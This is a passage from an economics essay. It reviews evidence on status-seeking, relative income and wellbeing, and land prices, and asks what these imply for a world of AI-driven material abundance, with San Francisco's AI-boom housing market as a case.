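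In the laboratory, everyone could see who had lost the chance to buy. Participants might have bid more because others were watching, or because the ceremony with the die made the shirt seem important. Imas and Madarász therefore ran two more experiments online, where participants were anonymous and never met. Instead of a shirt, the good was a print of a painting by one of the two economists.

In one of these experiments, 446 people each joined a group with three others. They named the most they would pay for the print if one, two or all three of the others could buy only after winning a coin toss. Among participants who learned that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did, the average bid rose from $3.67 with one coin toss to $4.35 with three, an increase of about 19 percent. Extra coin tosses made no significant difference for participants who learned that the others wanted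 it no more than they did.

Among those with keen rivals, 51 percent bid more as the risk of exclusion rose, 29 percent did not change their bids, and 20 percent bid less. Imas and Madarász classify the 51 percent as having a preference for exclusion. But when the rivals were less keen, 26 percent still raised their bids, although the theory predicts no effect in that case. The share of people who bid more because others' wishes would go unmet may therefore be closer to a quarter than a half.

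In the last experiment, 100 people said how much they would pay for a print. The median was $4 if everybody would have the chance to buy, and $6 if a computer would bar 40 of them at random. *What will be scarce?*, Imas's later essay on the economics of advanced AI, describes willingness to pay as having roughly doubled among anonymous subjects. But the doubling comes from the T-shirt experiment, where exclusion was public, and the effects in the fully anonymous experiments were smaller. Even with the smaller effect, a seller would have made more profit by turning away 40 percent of the customers if each print cost at least $2 to supply.

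The last experiment casts doubt on the hope that abundance will end rivalry, because nothing in it was scarce until somebody decided to exclude people. Imas and Madarász note that luxury brands have burned undamaged goods worth millions to protect their exclusivity. If machines could make a handbag for a dollar, the makers would have even more reason to limit its sale, since exclusivity would be nearly all they had to offer. Imas and a co-author have since found that exclusivity adds less value to art made with AI, so limiting sales may work less well for machine-made goods.

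### Platinum cards and visible spending

The laboratory experiments involved an unfamiliar good and a few dollars, but *Status Goods* (Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with a large Indonesian bank, whose platinum credit card normally required an income of about $35,500, far more than most Indonesians earned. The bank's callers offered 835 holders of its gold card an upgrade for about $26 a year. They offered some customers the platinum card itself and others a new card that had all the same benefits, including the higher credit limit, but looked like their old gold one.

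Of the customers offered the standard platinum card, 21.0 percent accepted, compared with 13.7 percent of those offered only its benefits. Since the services were identical, the difference reflects the wish for the card itself. When the bank called back some of those who had declined the benefits and offered a 25 percent discount, take-up rose by an estimated 3.7 percentage points, about half the increase associated with the card. The economists estimate the average value of the card's status at $15.50 a year but consider this figure only suggestive.

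Doubts about the gold card's benefits and offense at the offer probably don't explain the effect. Of the customers who declined and took part in a follow-up survey, only 1 percent said they doubted that the gold card would carry the same benefits, and none reported taking offense. The callers' script is a bigger concern. It promised buyers of the platinum card that "everybody will notice the difference when they see it", so part of the effect may come from the sales talk. Even with that promise, nearly four in five customers turned the platinum card down.

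A smaller experiment comes closer to what might happen under abundance. The bank offered 93 customers who already had platinum cards a more expensive "diamond" card with no extra functions. Of those who heard only the offer, 22 percent accepted, compared with 41 percent of those who were also told, truthfully, that the bank had lowered the income requirement for platinum. Their platinum cards worked as before but had become less exclusive, so more of them paid for something that other people still couldn't have. Hirsch's direct social scarcity works in the same way. The sample is too small to show how strong the effect is.

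Customers also seemed to use the cards for display. Bursztyn and colleagues compared the platinum customers with the lowest credit limits to the gold customers with the highest. Restaurants, bars and similar places accounted for 17.5 percent of the platinum customers' card transactions and 11.4 percent of the gold customers'. Platinum customers did not report eating out more often, so they apparently used this card instead of cash or another card. About half of them gave up a discount or cash-back reward by doing so. The bank had not assigned these cards at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

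The economist Ori Heffetz tested Veblen's claim about visible spending across a whole household budget. His interviewers asked 480 American adults how quickly they would notice that someone they had just met spent more than average on each of 31 categories, from jewelry to life insurance. He compared the answers with how steeply spending on each category rises as households spend more overall. His original paper, *A test of conspicuous consumption*, found that visibility predicts 18 percent of the differences between categories for the whole population, and up to a third for richer households.

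Heffetz (2018) repeated the survey ten years later in *Expenditure Visibility and Consumer Behavior*, and the visibility scores were almost identical despite the spread of smartphones and social media. He also asked how noticeable it is when people spend *less* than average, and what impression more or less spending makes. Together, these measures account for 73 percent of the differences between categories in how fast spending rises with a household's budget. It rises fastest where people notice extravagance more readily than thrift. This fits with the rich buying things to show their wealth, but people may instead learn to notice certain purchases because rich people buy them. Heffetz leaves the question open, and the platinum-card experiment is better evidence that people will pay to be seen.

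### Rank for itself or for what it brings

In a 2015 review of the research, the psychologists Cameron Anderson, John Hildreth and Laura Howland argued that the desire for status is a fundamental human motive. They set four tests for calling a motive fundamental. Whether people satisfy it must affect their long-term adjustment and health, not just their mood. It must drive many kinds of behavior in many settings. People must want its object for its own sake, and the motive must appear across cultures, ages, genders and personalities. The psychologists looked for evidence in nine areas, including how closely people watch their own standing and how they react to threats to it, and concluded that the desire for status meets all four tests.

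It is hardest to establish that people want status as an end in itself, because high status nearly always brings something else. The philosopher Joseph Heath points out that other people treat high-status individuals better, which improves almost every part of their lives. Parents may buy a more expensive house than their neighbors because the local school is better, without caring what the neighbors think. Similarly, 62 percent of respondents in a two-worlds survey preferred a relative advantage in clothes for job interviews, which is sensible for anyone who wants the job. The preference for a relative advantage in a child's IQ may be so common in Germany for the same reason, since parents know that other people's children will compete for the same university places.

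The income questions can't separate a desire for rank from a concern about what an income can buy. Behringer and colleagues told respondents to assume today's prices. But a country where everyone else earned €6,000 a month would be unlikely to have today's rents, and a respondent who thought of this might choose €3,000 without caring about rank. That person would be in the same position as the households bidding for the seafront plot.

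The online experiments with the art print give better evidence, because a buyer would never meet the people who had lost their chance and could not expect better treatment from them or anyone else as a result. At least some people therefore seem to want the advantage for itself, unless they were following a habit that benefits them elsewhere in life. Bursztyn and colleagues found another sign that the wish is partly about how people see themselves. Among 405 people they recruited online, those who first wrote about an event that had made them proud then showed less interest in gift certificates for luxury clothing than those who had written about their media habits. A similar test with 167 of the bank's customers was too small to give a clear answer.

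Material abundance would remove some of the practical reasons for wanting to rank above others. If excellent medical care and private tutoring cost almost nothing, nobody would need to earn more than the neighbors to get them. But rank would still help people get into sought-after schools, find attractive partners and win leadership jobs. Abundance also would not weaken any desire for rank as an end in itself.

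Abundance might make people more willing to give up income to have more than others. In Germany, respondents who were satisfied with their income were somewhat more likely to choose €3,000, the smaller sum that put them ahead, but this link was statistically significant only when the economists controlled for respondents' other attitudes. Behringer and colleagues suspect that people who feel short of money choose the larger sum because they need it, which hides some of their concern with rank. The evidence is mixed, since Solnick and Hemenway found no significant effect of income in 2005. Neither survey included people living in anything like material abundance.

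## Does other people's income lower a person's wellbeing?

People who choose to earn less as long as others earn even less may be wrong about how that would feel. Economists have therefore also studied whether people become less satisfied with their lives when those around them earn more. If they do, each person benefits less from a rise in everyone's income than from the same rise in their income alone.

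The simplest model of this is

wellbeing = ln(own income) − *b* × ln(average income of the reference group).

A person's reference group is the people they compare themselves with, such as neighbors or colleagues. Here *b* measures how strongly the group's income lowers the person's wellbeing. If *b* is 0, the group's income makes no difference. If *b* is 1, only the ratio of the person's income to the group's matters. A negative *b* would mean that people are happier when others earn more.

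When all incomes rise *k*-fold, each person's wellbeing changes by (1 − *b*) × ln *k*, so no one gains if *b* is 1. The change is the same as if only that person's income had risen, by a factor of *k* to the power 1 − *b*. With a tenfold rise and a *b* of 0.5, that factor is the square root of 10, or about 3.2.

| *b* | All incomes rise tenfold: same gain as own income alone rising | All incomes rise a thousandfold: same gain as own income alone rising |
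|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 0.25 | 5.6-fold | 178-fold |
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold |
| 0.75 | 1.8-fold | 5.6-fold |
| 0.9 | 1.3-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | No gain | No gain |
| 1.1 | A loss of a fifth | A loss of half |

The status weight *w* in the example of A and B measures the same thing as *b* on a different scale, where *b* = *w*/(1 + *w*). A's weight of 1 corresponds to a *b* of 0.5. The weight of 0.5 at which people in the Harvard survey would switch worlds corresponds to a *b* of 1/3.

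### Fifty years of the Easterlin paradox

The economist Richard Easterlin started the modern debate in 1974. He found that richer people were on average happier than poorer people in the same country, but that as the United States grew richer, Americans' reported happiness rose for some years and then fell back, with no lasting gain. A *b* close to 1 would explain both findings. Rich people would be happier because they compare themselves with people who have less, but raising everyone's income would leave that comparison unchanged. Easterlin still held this view late in life. "I'm less happy because everyone else is going up too," he said, in a remark quoted by the economics blog Econlife (2025) shortly after his death.

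Happiness could also stay flat as incomes grow because people get used to what they have, which economists call hedonic adaptation. Someone living alone on an island who adapted fully to each improvement would end up no happier, despite having nobody to compare themselves with. Growth may also bring pollution, congestion or weaker communities that offset its benefits. So even if happiness really has stayed flat, we cannot infer the size of *b* from that.

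Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox itself in 2008, using data from many more countries than Easterlin had in 1974. They found that people in rich countries were more satisfied than people in poor ones, and that satisfaction rose with income about as steeply between countries as within them. If people compare themselves with their compatriots, everyone in a country has the same reference income, so satisfaction should rise with the logarithm of income at the full rate within the country. Between countries, reference income rises along with own income, so the slope should be only 1 − *b* times as steep. Equal slopes therefore imply a *b* near zero. Their 2012 paper with Daniel Sacks also found that growth raised happiness over time, with "no evidence for a satiation point", according to the magazine Reason (2020).

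Easterlin's side replied that rich and poor countries differ in more than income. The countries that industrialized first were also the first to build welfare states and protect workers, which may be why they are happier. O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, calls this the head-start hypothesis. The Economics Observatory, a website where economists explain research to the public, partly supports it. Among wealthier nations, the link between income and wellbeing may come largely from better health and stronger social networks. In poor countries, income still seems to matter after accounting for these factors.

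The other main reply is that a survey covering only a few years can show happiness and income rising together even if neither the boom nor the bust has any lasting effect, because people become less happy in recessions and recover afterward. Easterlin therefore wanted to compare trends over at least ten years, and preferably longer. He and O'Connor also excluded 13 formerly communist countries whose data began only after their economies had collapsed. O'Connor says that even among those 13, happiness did not recover faster in the countries that grew faster, in answer to the possible objection that excluding them removes many of the cases in which growth and happiness rose together.

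Their 2022 analysis used two sets of surveys covering up to 123 countries and found no statistically significant long-run link between economic growth and happiness in either developed or less-developed countries. In India, happiness stagnated during a long period of rapid growth, and in Brazil it rose only modestly while income per person more than doubled. In O'Connor's data, Nigeria's income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, yet its people became less satisfied with their lives.

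But a statistically insignificant link can still be large. According to O'Connor, the largest estimate in the 2022 study implies that one extra percentage point of growth a year would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point. O'Connor considers this too slow to matter much, but a century of such growth makes a country only about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been. If the same relationship held, a tenfold rise in income would add about 2.3 points, which is a lot on a ten-point scale. At the 15 percent annual growth of Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, happiness would rise by one point in about seven years. The largest estimate may well be too high, but it shows that the data alone do not rule out large benefits from a very large economic expansion.

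O'Connor worked with Easterlin for years, so is hardly a neutral judge of the dispute. The review concludes that many critics have tested the short-run link, which nobody denies, and that growth alone does not amount to progress. It also notes that happiness rose over long periods in most of the countries studied, though it is unclear how much of this came from growth. Work by Mikucka and colleagues on 46 countries suggests that growth is more likely to go with rising happiness where income inequality does not rise and people continue to trust one another. Easterlin himself credited full employment and welfare policies.

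Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik raised a different challenge in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2026, arguing that people's use of the survey scale shifts as life improves. Suppose people rate their lives at 6 in one survey and again five years later, but in the second survey they rate their earlier lives at 5. One way to read this is that life got better and the standard for a 6 went up. Prati and Senik corrected for this rescaling using old American surveys that asked about both past and present, and concluded that Americans' wellbeing rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s.

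If they are right, the flat line at the center of the paradox is partly an artifact of measurement. But people may also remember the past as worse than it felt at the time. Higher standards may also change how people feel, not just how they use numbers. Someone who rates a once-enviable apartment a 5 because all their friends now have better ones may really enjoy it less.

### Does happiness level off with income?

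A 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that Americans' day-to-day mood stopped improving at an income of about $75,000 a year, though their overall judgment of their lives continued to rise. In 2021, the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth reported a conflicting result, using a smartphone app that asked more than 33,000 employed Americans how they felt at random moments. Mood kept improving with the logarithm of income well beyond $75,000.

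Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalyzed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as a mediator, and published the result in 2023. They found a plateau only among the least happy fifth or so of people. In this group, higher income went with less misery up to about $100,000 but made little difference after that, perhaps because money can't fix heartbreak or depression. For most other people, mood kept rising with income, and among the happiest it rose faster above $100,000.

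This undermines the idea that rich people's wants are soon satisfied, at least within the range of incomes in the survey. It doesn't show that a general rise in incomes would make everyone happier, because an American who earns $300,000 both has more money and ranks higher among Americans by income than one who earns $100,000. As O'Connor notes, evidence of this kind compares people at one point in time. It would look the same whether *b* were 0 or 1.

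### Neighbors, colleagues and public tax records

To estimate *b*, researchers need people who have similar incomes but different reference groups. For his 2005 paper, *Neighbors as Negatives*, the economist Erzo Luttmer matched about 10,000 Americans, surveyed in the late 1980s and again in the early 1990s, with the average earnings in their local areas. These areas had around 150,000 residents on average. He reported that people with richer neighbors were less happy than people with the same income and poorer neighbors. A rise in the neighbors' earnings lowered happiness by roughly as much as a similar fall in one's own income, which puts *b* near 1. The effect was stronger among people who socialized more with their neighbors, as one would expect if comparison was the cause.

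Studies of this kind may overstate *b*, the effect of others' income divided by the effect of one's own. Survey respondents often misreport their own income, which makes its effect look smaller than it is, while errors in the average over thousands of neighbors mostly cancel out. Unless researchers correct for this, the ratio comes out too high. Rich neighbors may also drive up rents, which hurts people whether or not they compare themselves with anyone.

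Christopher Boyce, Gordon Brown and Simon Moore argued in 2010 that people care about their income rank rather than how far their income is from the average. Using a survey that followed British adults over several years, they calculated each person's income rank among people of the same region, age group or education. Rank predicted life satisfaction, and once they controlled for it, neither a person's own income nor the group's average income improved the prediction. Comparisons with people who earned more had about 1.75 times as much weight as comparisons with people who earned less.

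If only rank matters, a tenfold rise in all incomes would not improve anyone's wellbeing, because it would leave every rank unchanged. But the British data can't establish that only rank matters. Rank and income move closely together within a country, so their effects are hard to separate. More importantly, comparing richer and poorer Britons cannot show what would happen to all of them if Britain became ten times as rich.

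An experiment at the University of California avoids the difficulty of comparing people who live in different places. In 2008, the *Sacramento Bee* newspaper put the pay of all California state employees online. For *Inequality at Work* (2011), Card, Mas and colleagues emailed a random selection of staff at three campuses about the website, then surveyed all staff there about their jobs a few days later. The email raised the share of people who had used the site from 20 percent to nearly 50 percent, and four-fifths of the new users looked up colleagues in their own department.

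Nobody's pay had changed, so the experiment isolates how people react to learning how their pay compares with their coworkers'. Those who earned less than the median for their department and job type became less satisfied and more likely to look for another job, while those above the median were no more satisfied than before. The reaction was strongest in the lowest-paid quarter, and it followed rank more closely than the size of the pay gap.

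The simple formula implies that learning that colleagues earn less pleases people much as learning that they earn more upsets them, but only the second effect appeared. Job satisfaction is also narrower than life satisfaction, and an employee who learns that a colleague gets more for the same work may feel unfairly treated without minding that other people are rich. Just over a fifth of employees answered the survey, though Card and colleagues checked whether the email had affected who responded. They also sent some staff a placebo email about a website that listed only top administrators' pay, to see whether merely raising the subject of inequality changed people's answers.

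Norway's tax records had long been public, but few people looked at them until newspapers put them online in 2001. Anyone could then look up a neighbor's income in seconds. Ricardo Perez-Truglia studied the change in a 2020 paper in the *American Economic Review*, using surveys from 1985 to 2013. After the records went online, the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians grew by 29 percent, and the gap in life satisfaction grew by 21 percent.

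Since the online records hardly changed anyone's income, the wider gap in wellbeing between rich and poor is strong evidence that relative income affects wellbeing. Envy may not be the reason, because Norwegians may have started treating each other differently once they knew each other's incomes. The wider gap also doesn't show whether average wellbeing rose or fell, which depends on how much the rich gained and the poor lost.

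### When other people's success is good news

The economist Albert Hirschman described a case in 1973 where *b* would be negative. Traffic is stopped in a tunnel with two lanes going the same way, and then one lane starts to move. Drivers in the other lane feel better at first, because they expect that the jam has cleared ahead and they will soon move too. Hirschman called this the tunnel effect, and he thought people in a fast-growing country could welcome others' gains for the same reason. But if the drivers' own lane stays stuck, they become angry, and some may try to cross illegally into the other lane.

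Card and colleagues found that lower-paid employees became less satisfied when they learned that their co-workers earned more. If employees took co-workers' pay as a sign of what they could expect to earn later, the news should have made them more satisfied. Elsewhere, the prospect of higher pay seems to outweigh the unfavorable comparison. In a 2004 study of Russian households, Senik found that people were more satisfied when others like them earned more. Russia's economy was in turmoil at the time, and people may have had little else to go on when guessing their own future. Danish researchers have found that workers' job satisfaction also rises with their co-workers' average pay, so the effect is not limited to societies in upheaval.

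Part of the difference may come from how people learn about others' incomes and whether they can hope to catch up. A university clerk who looks up the pay of a colleague in the same grade finds an existing gap, while a young worker in a well-paying firm sees what they could earn there later.

The best-known test with random gains comes from the Dutch Postcode Lottery, which picks a postcode at random each week and gives prizes to every ticket holder there. Peter Kuhn and colleagues surveyed winners, their neighbors and people in other postcodes about six months later. The typical prize was worth several months' income, and one household on the street also won a BMW. As Card and colleagues note, the neighbors of winners were no less happy than other people. But those who lived next door to a winner had spent more on cars, so the prizes did affect their behavior.

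This is weak evidence that *b* is zero, because the winners were no happier than other people either. A survey that showed no effect of several months' income on the people who received it could hardly detect a smaller effect on their neighbours. A lottery prize is also no evidence of the winner's merit, so it may raise their standing less than a promotion would.

### A model in which growth makes people worse off

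In the formulas so far, a general rise in incomes can do harm only if *b* is above 1. *Technological Advance, Social Fragmentation and Welfare* (Bosworth and Snower, 2021) shows how growth could do harm even if people care only moderately about status. It starts from the idea, mentioned earlier, that technology does little to reduce the time friendship takes.

In the model, people differ in ability and sort themselves into social groups. They enjoy the company of their own group and compare themselves only with outsiders, feeling pride toward those with fewer positional goods and envy toward those with more. When the most able member of a group decides whether to include one more person of lower ability, they weigh gaining a friend against losing the pride they feel toward that person. As productivity rises, the difference in what the two can buy grows, so there is more pride to lose, and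 the group becomes more exclusive.

When friendship takes no time away from work, the size of a group as a share of the population is

*N* = *α* / (*βπ*(1 − *γ*)).

Here *α* is the value of friendship, *β* is productivity, *π* is the strength of pride and *γ* is the share of goods that are not positional. If productivity doubles, groups shrink by half. The most able members choose the smaller size, but everyone else in the group would have preferred a larger one. People dropped from the top group join the next group, which then drops some of its own members, and so on down to the bottom.

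In Bosworth and Snower's model, growth gives people more ordinary goods, but they lose friends and spend more of their lives comparing themselves with outsiders. While productivity is low, everyone belongs to a single group and growth benefits everyone. Later, growth can make people worse off on average if positional goods make up a large enough share of what they buy. At very high productivity, people have almost no friendship left to lose, so growth raises wellbeing again. Bosworth and Snower dismiss this last stage as unrealistic because people could not bear to live in such a society.

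They then ask whether Britain could be in the harmful stage. The answer depends on whether *γ* is below a threshold:

(value of friendship / value of market income) × (*ε* + *π*) / 2*π*,

where *ε* is the strength of envy. They set *ε* at 1 and *π* at 1/1.75, following Boyce and colleagues, which makes the second factor 1.375. For the first factor, they use research on how much extra income would raise life satisfaction as much as seeing friends and neighbors often does. This puts the average Briton's relationships at £172,019 a year, about four times the median income of £42,515. After allowing for the fact that each extra pound adds less satisfaction, they arrive at a ratio of 1.42.

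Bosworth and Snower report a threshold of 0.64. Since they take positional goods to be at least 20 percent of consumption, *γ* is at most 0.8, and they conclude that harmful growth is a realistic possibility. But 1.42 times 1.375 is 1.95, not 0.64. In an earlier version of the paper (Bosworth and Snower, 2019), they did not adjust for the declining value of money and got a threshold of 5.57, or 0.65 if relationships were worth only £20,000 a year. Because *γ* is a share and can't exceed 1, thresholds of 1.95 and 5.57 would mean that growth always does harm, even in an economy with no positional goods. That makes no sense in this model, because people have no reason to narrow their circle of friends if there are no positional goods to show off.

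The British figures don't fit the model. The formula for group size makes the ratio of friendship to income equal to *π*(1 − *γ*)*N*². A group can't be larger than the whole population, so *N* is at most 1 and the ratio at most 0.57. A ratio of 1.42 would put all Britons in one group, in the early stage where growth is good for everyone. Within the ratios the model allows, growth can lower average wellbeing only when *γ* is below about 0.44, meaning that more than 56 percent of what people buy is positional. That is far above Bosworth and Snower's figure of 20 percent, though they give it only as a minimum.

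The figure of £172,019 is also doubtful. It is so high partly because extra income raises life satisfaction so little in the survey data, and people who are already cheerful probably see more of their friends. The calibration therefore gives no reason to believe that growth is making Britons worse off. The mechanism could still be real, and it would matter more under abundance if, as Bosworth and Snower suggest, people spend a growing share of their income on positional goods once they have enough of everything else.

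### From small differences to a thousandfold rise

Estimates of *b* range from about 0 in Stevenson and Wolfers's comparison between countries to about 1 in Luttmer's comparison between neighborhoods. The experiments with pay and tax records make 0 implausible, at least for people who can see what others earn. The evidence for 1 is weaker, because errors in reported income and high local rents could both have raised the estimate. A value in between seems most likely, but the benefit of growth varies widely within that range. If all incomes rose a thousandfold, the gain in wellbeing would match that from a 178-fold rise in one's own income alone if *b* were 0.25, but only that from a doubling if *b* were 0.9.

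Even a precise estimate of *b* would not settle what happens if everyone becomes a thousand times richer, because average earnings in Luttmer's neighborhoods differed only modestly. The logarithm is a convenient curve that fits the incomes people actually have, but it may not hold far above them. If the benefits of own income flatten out at some very high level while people keep comparing themselves with others, *b* would in effect rise as everyone got richer, and could pass 1.

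On the other hand, people might not compare themselves with others on much of what abundance could bring. Easterlin thought that people compare less, and adapt less, in health and family life than in money. This fits the surveys in which few people would accept worse health to be healthier than others. A cure for dementia would help a patient whether or not the neighbors could get the cure too. It might appear in national accounts as a small addition to income, so a *b* estimated from income would understate its value.

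The reference group could change as well. People who compare themselves with their parents, or with their own lives ten years earlier, would feel the full benefit of a sudden economic expansion, at least for a while, but those who compare themselves with the owners of AI companies might feel poorer than before. Researchers usually have to guess whom their subjects compare themselves with, and they can't assume that this will stay the same when everyone's circumstances change.

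Incomes would also almost certainly rise at different rates. Suppose that the average income in someone's reference group rises tenfold but their own rises only fivefold. Their wellbeing changes by ln 5 − *b* × ln 10, which is negative if *b* is above 0.70. With a *b* of 0.75, they would be slightly less happy despite earning five times as much. The outcome then depends on whether they expect to catch up. In the first years of an expansion, they might see others' gains as a sign that their own income would soon rise, as Hirschman's driver did. If those gains came from owning capital they did not have, the hope would probably not last.

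## Would land and location stay scarce?

Even people who never compare themselves with their neighbors have to bid against them for somewhere to live. To see how growth affects the price of land, consider two identical apartments, one next to a town's offices and the other an hour away, where land is so plentiful that it adds nothing to the cost of housing. Someone who commutes 20 days a month saves 40 hours by living near the offices. If they value an hour at $25, they will pay up to $1,000 a month more to live there. Economists call this extra payment land rent. The owner receives it for the plot's location, not for the building.

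If everyone's pay doubles, an hour saved on commuting is worth $50 instead of $25, and the rent on land next to the offices rises from $1,000 to $2,000. For most goods, a higher price leads producers to make more, which brings the price back down. Nobody can make more land next to the offices, so its owners receive the whole increase. David Ricardo concluded in 1817 that growth would benefit landlords more than anyone else. But if a new railway then halves the commute, the rent falls back to $1,000, even though pay is still doubled. Abundance could therefore raise land rent by increasing incomes or lower it by providing better substitutes for living nearby.

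Raw land is plentiful. San Francisco has more than 826,000 people on roughly 46.7 square miles, according to Fortune (2026), and at that density the whole US population would fit into about an eighth of California. Building space is scarcer because planning rules limit how many homes may stand on a plot, but a city can change its rules. Only particular places are fixed in supply, since no rule change can create a second headland with the same view or duplicate the street where someone's parents live.

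### What house prices show

*No Price Like Home* (Knoll, Schularick and Steger, 2017) tracks house prices in 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012. Adjusted for inflation, the average price in the 1960s was not much higher than just before the First World War. It then rose sharply, and by 2012 it was 3.3 times its 1950 level.

The economists split this rise between buildings and land. Construction costs had gone up by a factor of 1.5 after inflation. Assuming that land accounts for half the value of a home, they calculated that land prices must have risen by a factor of 7.5 to explain the rest. The share of the increase that comes from land is then

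0.5 × ln 7.5 / ln 3.3 = 84 percent.

If land makes up a quarter of a home's value, its contribution is 76 percent, and if it makes up three-quarters, 92 percent. By country, land's contribution ranges from 73 percent in the United Kingdom to 96 percent in Finland, with the United States at 89 percent. Most of the land prices are calculated rather than observed, but they moved closely with independent records in four countries.

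In this calculation, "land" means everything that construction costs do not explain. That includes the value of permission to build a home, which raises the price of a plot when a city grants few permissions. So the 84 percent does not separate the part of the rise caused by a physical shortage of good locations from the part caused by planning rules.

Ricardo's view that growth makes land more expensive does not fit the decades before 1950 well. Population and incomes grew substantially, yet Knoll and colleagues found that residential land cost about the same after inflation just before the First World War as in the late 19th century, and then became cheaper between the wars. Railways, streetcars and cars probably held prices down by bringing more land within reach of city jobs. Zoning was also rare before the 1920s.

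One way to detect the effect of planning rules is to compare the cost of adding a floor to a building with the price the new apartments would sell for. If the cost is much lower and nobody adds the floor, something other than a shortage of land must be stopping builders. Another way is to compare what happens in different cities when demand rises.

### San Francisco in the AI boom

In August 2025, Axios' *AI hiring spree pushes San Francisco rents to pre-pandemic levels* (2025) cited an estimate from the property website Zillow that San Francisco was about 140,000 homes short. By June 2026, the city's median rent was $3,446 a month, up 16.9 percent in a year, according to Apartment List's *San Francisco Rent Report* (2026). Over the same year, rents rose only 0.8 percent across California and fell 1.5 percent nationwide. Michigan Public's *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'* (2026)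 reported that the median sale price had also risen, by 25 percent in a year, and that some homes attracted 50 offers. In ABC7 San Francisco's *AI wealth ignites San Francisco home prices while Oakland stagnates* (2026), one agent said that a house sells for "what the wealthiest guy in the room is willing to buy". This is similar to the auction for the seafront plot, except that there the second-wealthiest bidder set the price.

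In Oakland, across the bay, a typical one-bedroom apartment cost about $2,000 a month, half as much as in San Francisco. Oakland had apartments to spare, and some buildings downtown were going into foreclosure. The $2,000 gap isn't a pure measure of land rent, because the apartments and neighborhoods differ, but it shows how much more people will pay to live in San Francisco.

AI money is the most obvious of several explanations for the boom. Part of the increase was a recovery from the pandemic, when many people left the city. In its report for January 2026, the San Francisco Controller's Office noted that asking rents, adjusted for inflation, were still below their 2019 level. Employers were also calling people back to the office. National conditions can't explain the rise, since home prices were falling in most big American metropolitan areas in August (Williams 2026, *Home prices fall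 in most major US cities as housing market cools*).

The city had not simply filled up with workers, either. Ted Egan, the city's chief economist, reports in *AI's Role in San Francisco's Economic Recovery* (2026) that Bay Area startups raised $405.5 billion in venture capital from 2023 to 2025, about three times as much after inflation as in the dot-com boom of 1997 to 2000. But San Francisco lost 46,900 jobs from 2023 to 2025, whereas it gained 42,300 in the dot-com boom. Employment was growing again by mid-2026, when rents were rising fastest. Most of the new jobs were in health care and tourism, so some of the demand for housing had little to do with AI.

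Egan attributes the spike in rents to a rapid rise in demand combined with the city's "chronic supply rigidities". The evidence for supply rigidities is strong. Asking rents rose 14 percent from March to July 2026, yet *Status of the San Francisco Economy* (San Francisco Controller's Office, 2026) found no sustained increase in housing permits. *SF's Housing Shortfall Could Mean Taller Buildings and More Upzoning* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the state expected the city to issue 29,000 permits by January 2027, but the city had issued just 7,000 by late November. Builders had finished only 402 homes that year by early December, which put the city on course for a 30-year low (Whalen, 2026, *San Francisco on track to hit 30-year low in housing production*).

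Austin, another technology center, had built so many apartments that its rents were falling, according to CoStar News' *Two tech hubs, two trends* (2026). Rents were also falling in Los Angeles, and The Real Deal's *SF rents up 13% as LA prices fall* (2026) lists differences in supply among the main reasons for the contrast with San Francisco. These comparisons are only suggestive, because neither city received a share of AI investment close to San Francisco's. San Francisco's strict rules were also in place during the pandemic, when its rents fell, so they did not start the boom, but they probably helped turn higher demand into higher prices instead of more homes.

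Housing researchers disagree about how much looser rules would help. Some argue that looser rules would do little for most families who struggle with rent, and that stagnant wages and the concentration of good jobs in a few cities matter more. The San Francisco mayor's 2025 rezoning proposal aimed for 36,200 new homes by 2031, only about a quarter of the estimated shortage.

In San Francisco, where some people have become much richer than the rest, a health-care worker who wanted two bedrooms settled for one after other applicants bid up the rent. Under material abundance his income would rise too, and the effect on rents would then depend on what else people wanted to buy.

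### When automation raises rents

A theoretical paper from September 2026, *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026), examines this case. Everyone in the model owns some of a basic resource, which they can consume directly or turn into machine-made goods. They may also own some of a fixed-supply good such as land. Automation lets each unit of the resource produce more goods. If people agree on how much they value land relative to the resource, then

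*pS* = (*β*/*γ*)(*M* − *qX*).

The left side is the total rent of the land, its price *p* times its quantity *S*. *M* is the total amount of the resource, and *qX* is the part that goes into machine-made goods, their price *q* times their quantity *X*. The ratio *β*/*γ* measures how much people care about land compared with consuming the resource directly.

Suppose *M* is 100, *β* and *γ* are equal, and 40 units go into machine-made goods. The total rent is then 60. If automation makes those goods much cheaper and people soon have all they want, so that only 10 units go into them, people use the 30 units saved to bid for land and to consume directly, and the rent rises to 90. But if people respond to lower prices by buying so many more goods that 70 units go into them, the rent falls to 30. However cheap each good becomes, rents rise only if people spend less of the resource on machine-made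 goods in total.

Which of these happens depends on how quickly people tire of extra goods. Song measures this with *ρ*, the percentage by which the value of one more unit falls when someone has 1 percent more. In one simulation, everyone has 10 units of the resource and one unit of land, and productivity rises from 0.1 to 10,000. With a *ρ* of 1.8, the price of land rises from about 2.8 to 9.9. With a *ρ* of 1 it stays at 3.3, and with a *ρ* of 0.6 it falls from about 3.8 to almost nothing. These made-up numbers illustrate the theory, and Song does not estimate *ρ* for any real economy.

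The last result sounds like the end of scarcity, but the model measures prices in units of the basic resource. Machine-made goods have become cheaper still. When everyone has the same tastes and possessions, the price of land in terms of machine-made goods is

*p*/*q* = *βN* / (*S* × *v*′(*X*/*N*)),

where *N* is the number of people and *v*′ is the value each of them places on one more machine-made good. As people get more of these goods, *v*′ falls, so land always becomes more expensive relative to them. Even in the simulation where land rent almost disappears, a unit of land ends up trading for over a thousand times as many machine-made goods as before.

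Korinek also relies on relative prices when he argues that scarcity will outlast human-level AI. He thinks that land, which robots cannot reproduce, may become more expensive relative to computers and robots, and so may housing, energy and food. He suggests that in the very long run, matter and energy may be the only limits left. This is a good argument that prices and trade-offs will survive, but it does not show how much of their income people will have to spend on land.

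If people's wants for machine-made goods are satiable, as Drexler hopes, *ρ* is high and land rent rises. Satiable wants would therefore make people less eager to fight over ordinary goods but lead them to bid more for land. The economist Philip Trammell argues that new kinds of products can displace scarce ones. If he is right, people might keep spending as much as before on machine-made goods.

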